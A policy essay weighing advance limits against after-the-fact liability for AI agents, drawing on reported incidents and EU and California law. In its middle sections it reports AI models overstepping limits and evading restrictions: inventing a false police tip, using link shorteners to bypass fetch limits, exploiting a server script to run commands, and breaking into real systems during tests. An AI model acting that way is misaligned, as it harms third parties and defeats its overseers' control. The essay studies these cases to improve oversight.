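**Sending a message.** A company should cap the number of messages its AI agent can send and leave most of the content to later correction and liability. One message seldom does much harm, but an agent sending 20 a second could reach 50,000 people in about 42 minutes. A cap of 100 an hour would hold it to about 70 in the same time. The cap matters because nobody can reliably recall a message once someone has read it, and a rule-maker can limit the number of messages far more easily than their content. Liability can cover most content because recipients can usually find the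 sender if the agent writes from a known account, and most senders can pay for the harm a typical message does. A person should still read any message to police, courts or regulators, and any that commits the user to a contract, before it is sent. These are rare enough for a person to read each one properly.

**Making a small purchase.** This is the easiest case because the buyer can often return the goods, the payment card identifies who is responsible, and the loss cannot exceed the amount spent. But a limit on each purchase is not enough. An agent that gets stuck in a loop and spends £40 every ten seconds will spend £115,200 in eight hours without breaking a limit of £40 per purchase. A daily limit of £200 would stop it after five purchases. Checks on individual orders failed in the same way in automated trading, when traders' programs split a large mistaken order into small ones that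 each passed.

An AI agent can take seconds to delete a production database, which holds the records a business is currently using, such as its customers' orders. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders an hour and backs up its records at midnight. If an agent deletes the database at 6 p.m., the shop loses the records of 3,600 orders even if the backup works. The shop knows whose agent did it, but a small business may be unable to compensate all its customers. The safe limit is easy to specify, because an agent that writes software or answers customers' questions rarely needs permission to delete everything. The shop can also delay permanent deletion for a week, so that someone has time to notice the mistake.

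**Probing another organisation's computers.** An agent searching for security weaknesses may find one and copy private data before anyone at its own organisation or the target knows, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The victim may never learn who was responsible, and the harm can far exceed what a small company could pay. Security firms do this work legitimately, with written permission from the organisation they are testing, so an agent can be limited to a list of permitted addresses.

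| Action | Before or during it | Afterwards | Main reason for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Cap the number; have a person approve messages to authorities and binding offers | Correction, and liability for the content | A program can count messages but cannot reliably judge whether they are true |
| Making a small purchase | Cap each purchase and the daily total | Refunds and ordinary liability | The loss is small, the buyer is known, and money repairs it |
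| Deleting a production database | Withhold permission; require approval and a delay; test the backups | Liability to customers | The harm takes seconds and may be permanent, but legitimate requests are rare |
| Probing another organisation's computers | Block every address without written permission; stop the agent automatically if it tries one | Liability and prosecution, supported by logs | Nobody can undo the copying of data, and victims may not find the culprit |

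The table requires human approval only for rare actions, because Breeden's doubt about people approving everything an agent does applies here too. The table also assumes that an agent performs each action through a tool meant for that purpose. An agent that can run any command might delete a database without using the delete function, so the database itself has to enforce the restriction.

### The false police tip

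In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented small tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending information to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model said that it might have information and recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

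Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), although Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

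The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Other cases involved running commands on a server, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on what the model could fetch. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. But the report is the company's own account, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. People outside the company therefore can't use it to calculate how often such cases occur.

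An advance limit could have prevented the tip, but Anthropic's limits had a gap. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, signing in to websites or opening accounts on them, giving out personal details, and sending anything that could do damage. They did not bar it from submitting forms. A list of forbidden acts covers only the acts its author thought of. A technical block that let the model read pages but not send data to them would have stopped the tip even if no one had foreseen that the model might use a police website. The block would also have ruled out many of the tasks the test was meant to cover, but Anthropic could have tested those on copies of websites, much as RTS 6 requires trading firms to test an algorithm away from the live market.

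Even an alert one second later would have been too late to prevent the tip, because the model completed it in a single step. After such an alert, however, Anthropic could have telephoned the police the next morning. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have had a false lead on file for up to 81 days. Faster detection would have mattered more in another case that Bot Mutiny describes. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool, so it found a script on the server that returned any file on request. It used the script to get the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and exploited the flaw to run commands. A monitor could have ended the task at several points before the last step.

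Liability would probably have changed nothing after the event. The police did not know they had a claim against anyone, since the form was anonymous, and their losses were close to zero. Laws against false reports usually punish people who know the information is false, and no person at Anthropic knew the form existed. The company could certainly have paid damages. Liability could only have had an effect earlier, by making the company fear what a worse incident might cost.

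### When the boundary itself fails

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products, as is usual in such tests.

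Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. It found no further case of similar severity. As in the flash crash, the records already existed, and the difficulty was knowing where to look.

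The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and affected real people and organisations. That rate comes from one difficult task with the usual safeguards disabled, so it does not show how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same. But it suggests that a tester cannot rely on the model to stay within limits that nothing enforces.

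Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report was "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. An instruction to an agent therefore resembles a soft block, which the Citigroup trader could click through, more than a hard one. A network that blocks connections to outside addresses works whatever the model is trying to do. The tests with the configuration error were supposed to have such a barrier, but nobody noticed that it was missing. As a simple precaution, the test software could try to reach an outside address before the model starts, and stop if it succeeds. A similarly simple check on the eighth server could have prevented Knight Capital's failure.

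Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer system that combines several controls. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This puts the automatic stop before the human decision, which Knight failed to do. The company also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. When Anthropic tested separate new tooling on the cases in the October report, the tooling blocked all of them, but this is a weak test because the designers already knew those cases. The rates of missed attempts and false alarms on unfamiliar tasks would be a much better measure.

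### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is an ex ante control, like a trading firm's kill switch. The safe-state requirement addresses a danger of sudden stops, which can, for example, leave a trading firm with a half-finished hedge. But the article relies on a person to press the button and does not expressly require an automatic stop, which the cases of Knight and the Tokyo exchange suggest is often necessary.

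The duty covers only high-risk systems, and it does not apply yet. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and the safety of critical infrastructure, along with AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants will normally need a stop function, while one that buys office supplies will not. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted that summer, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

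The financial uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting the terms of life and health insurance. Trading systems are not on the list, although some summaries of the Act include them. Trading algorithms remain subject to MiFID II and RTS 6, which are older and already in force, so a firm that uses an AI agent to trade still needs a kill function.

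The new Product Liability Directive is an ex post control that makes manufacturers strictly liable for the harm their defective products cause. It applies to products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, so an ex ante rule can make a later claim easier to win.

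The directive would rarely help in the four cases above, because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of data that they do not use for work. If an agent destroys someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim. A shop that loses its order database, a company whose computers an agent has broken into, and a person whose only loss is money spent on unwanted goods would all have to rely on other law.

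The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on carelessness therefore depend on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

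California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them strictly liable. The victim still has to prove the case, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was to blame. If an agent deletes a customer's records, for instance, neither its developer nor its user can use the agent's autonomy as a defense, though each can still argue that the other was at fault.

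| Rule | Kind | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ex ante | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Covers only high-risk systems and relies on a person to stop them |
| Product Liability Directive | Ex post, strict liability | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Excludes businesses' losses and purely financial ones |
| AI Liability Directive | Ex post, based on fault | Withdrawn | Never became law |
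| California's AB 316 | Ex post, removes a defence | In force since January 2026 | Leaves the victim to prove fault and causation |

Courts will have to settle much of the rest. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts disputes over an agent's "state of mind" and over how industry standards should inform judgments of negligence. Courts may find few such standards. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* reports that fewer than 20 percent of agent developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 percent reported an external safety evaluation. Some developers may do more than they disclose, but a judge can hardly compare a company with its industry's usual practice when so few developers publish what they do.

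### The case for letting liability lead

Supporters of liability argue that a list of forbidden acts will leave some out. Anthropic's instructions contained a carefully written list, and the model did something that was not on it. A legislature writing rules for every kind of agent would miss far more. Liability can still apply to acts the rules missed, as it did to Knight's reused software flag, and it lets the developer choose the precautions.

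In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development and use of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability. Because no court could collect damages after a true catastrophe, he proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked causing an uninsurable disaster. The amount would reflect that risk.

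In simplified form, the extra payment for each smaller accident would be

*probability of the disaster × its harm / probability of the smaller accident*.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of harm, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a successful claim. The expected cost of the disaster is £100 million a year, so the extra payment on a successful claim would be £10 billion. A developer expecting to pay that once in a hundred years would have the right incentive to prevent the disaster, even though nobody could sue over the disaster itself.

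Few companies could pay £10 billion, so Weil would also require liability insurance. The premium would encourage care and could also supply some of the warning that a market price gives. Chan and colleagues suggest one source of data for setting premiums, an oversight layer that can record how often people reject each agent's attempted actions.

This is a serious answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the right payment would be £1 billion, and if it were 1 in 1,000, £100 billion. A court would have to choose among such figures after an accident that may have done very little harm. The method also works only if disasters come with smaller accidents that victims can trace to a developer. The false tip, for example, could not be traced until Anthropic reported it.

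Large penalties could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it kept searching, and it published the result. A company facing billions in damages for each discovery might search less thoroughly. Chan and colleagues point to confidential reporting in aviation as a way to reduce this reluctance. A court could also reduce damages for companies that report promptly, but if outsiders are unlikely to find an incident, the reduction would have to be very large to make searching worthwhile.

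### The case for limits in advance

People who favor limits before the act argue that damages are a poor substitute for what some accidents destroy. Money does not bring back someone who dies because a hospital's systems fail, or make stolen medical records private again. Even a rich and careful company pays only after the injury. If the harm is large enough, there may be nobody left who can pay, or nobody left to compensate.

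They can also reject the claim that a rule-maker must foresee every danger. A list of permitted acts depends less on foresight than a list of forbidden ones. An agent that can connect to only three addresses cannot submit a false tip to the police, even if nobody considered that risk. Similarly, a spending cap limits the loss whether the cause is a software fault, a thief or a misunderstanding.

The threat of punishment may also influence AI agents less than it influences people. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent theory, which studies how someone can get another person to act in their interests. The usual tools are rewards, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that these may not work well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot easily interpret. For example, fear of prison may stop an employee who finds a way into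 a stranger's server, but to stop an AI agent, the law has to influence the company behind it months before the agent acts.

If a permission list makes an agent ask before visiting each new website, the agent saves its owner little time, and the owner will be tempted to approve everything. Citigroup's traders did much the same when they raised limits that got in their way. Liability gives the owner a reason to keep the permissions narrow, and an insurer could refuse to cover an agent whose user had removed the restrictions. Outside inspection would also help. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's disclosures underscored the need for independent, credible verification by third parties.

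The two sides are therefore closer on deleting databases and probing computers than their general arguments suggest. A ban on unauthorised access does not require anyone to predict how an agent will break in, and almost no legitimate user needs an exception. The dispute over messages is harder to settle because an agent has to write freely to be useful, and no limit on volume would have caught the false tip, which was a single short message.
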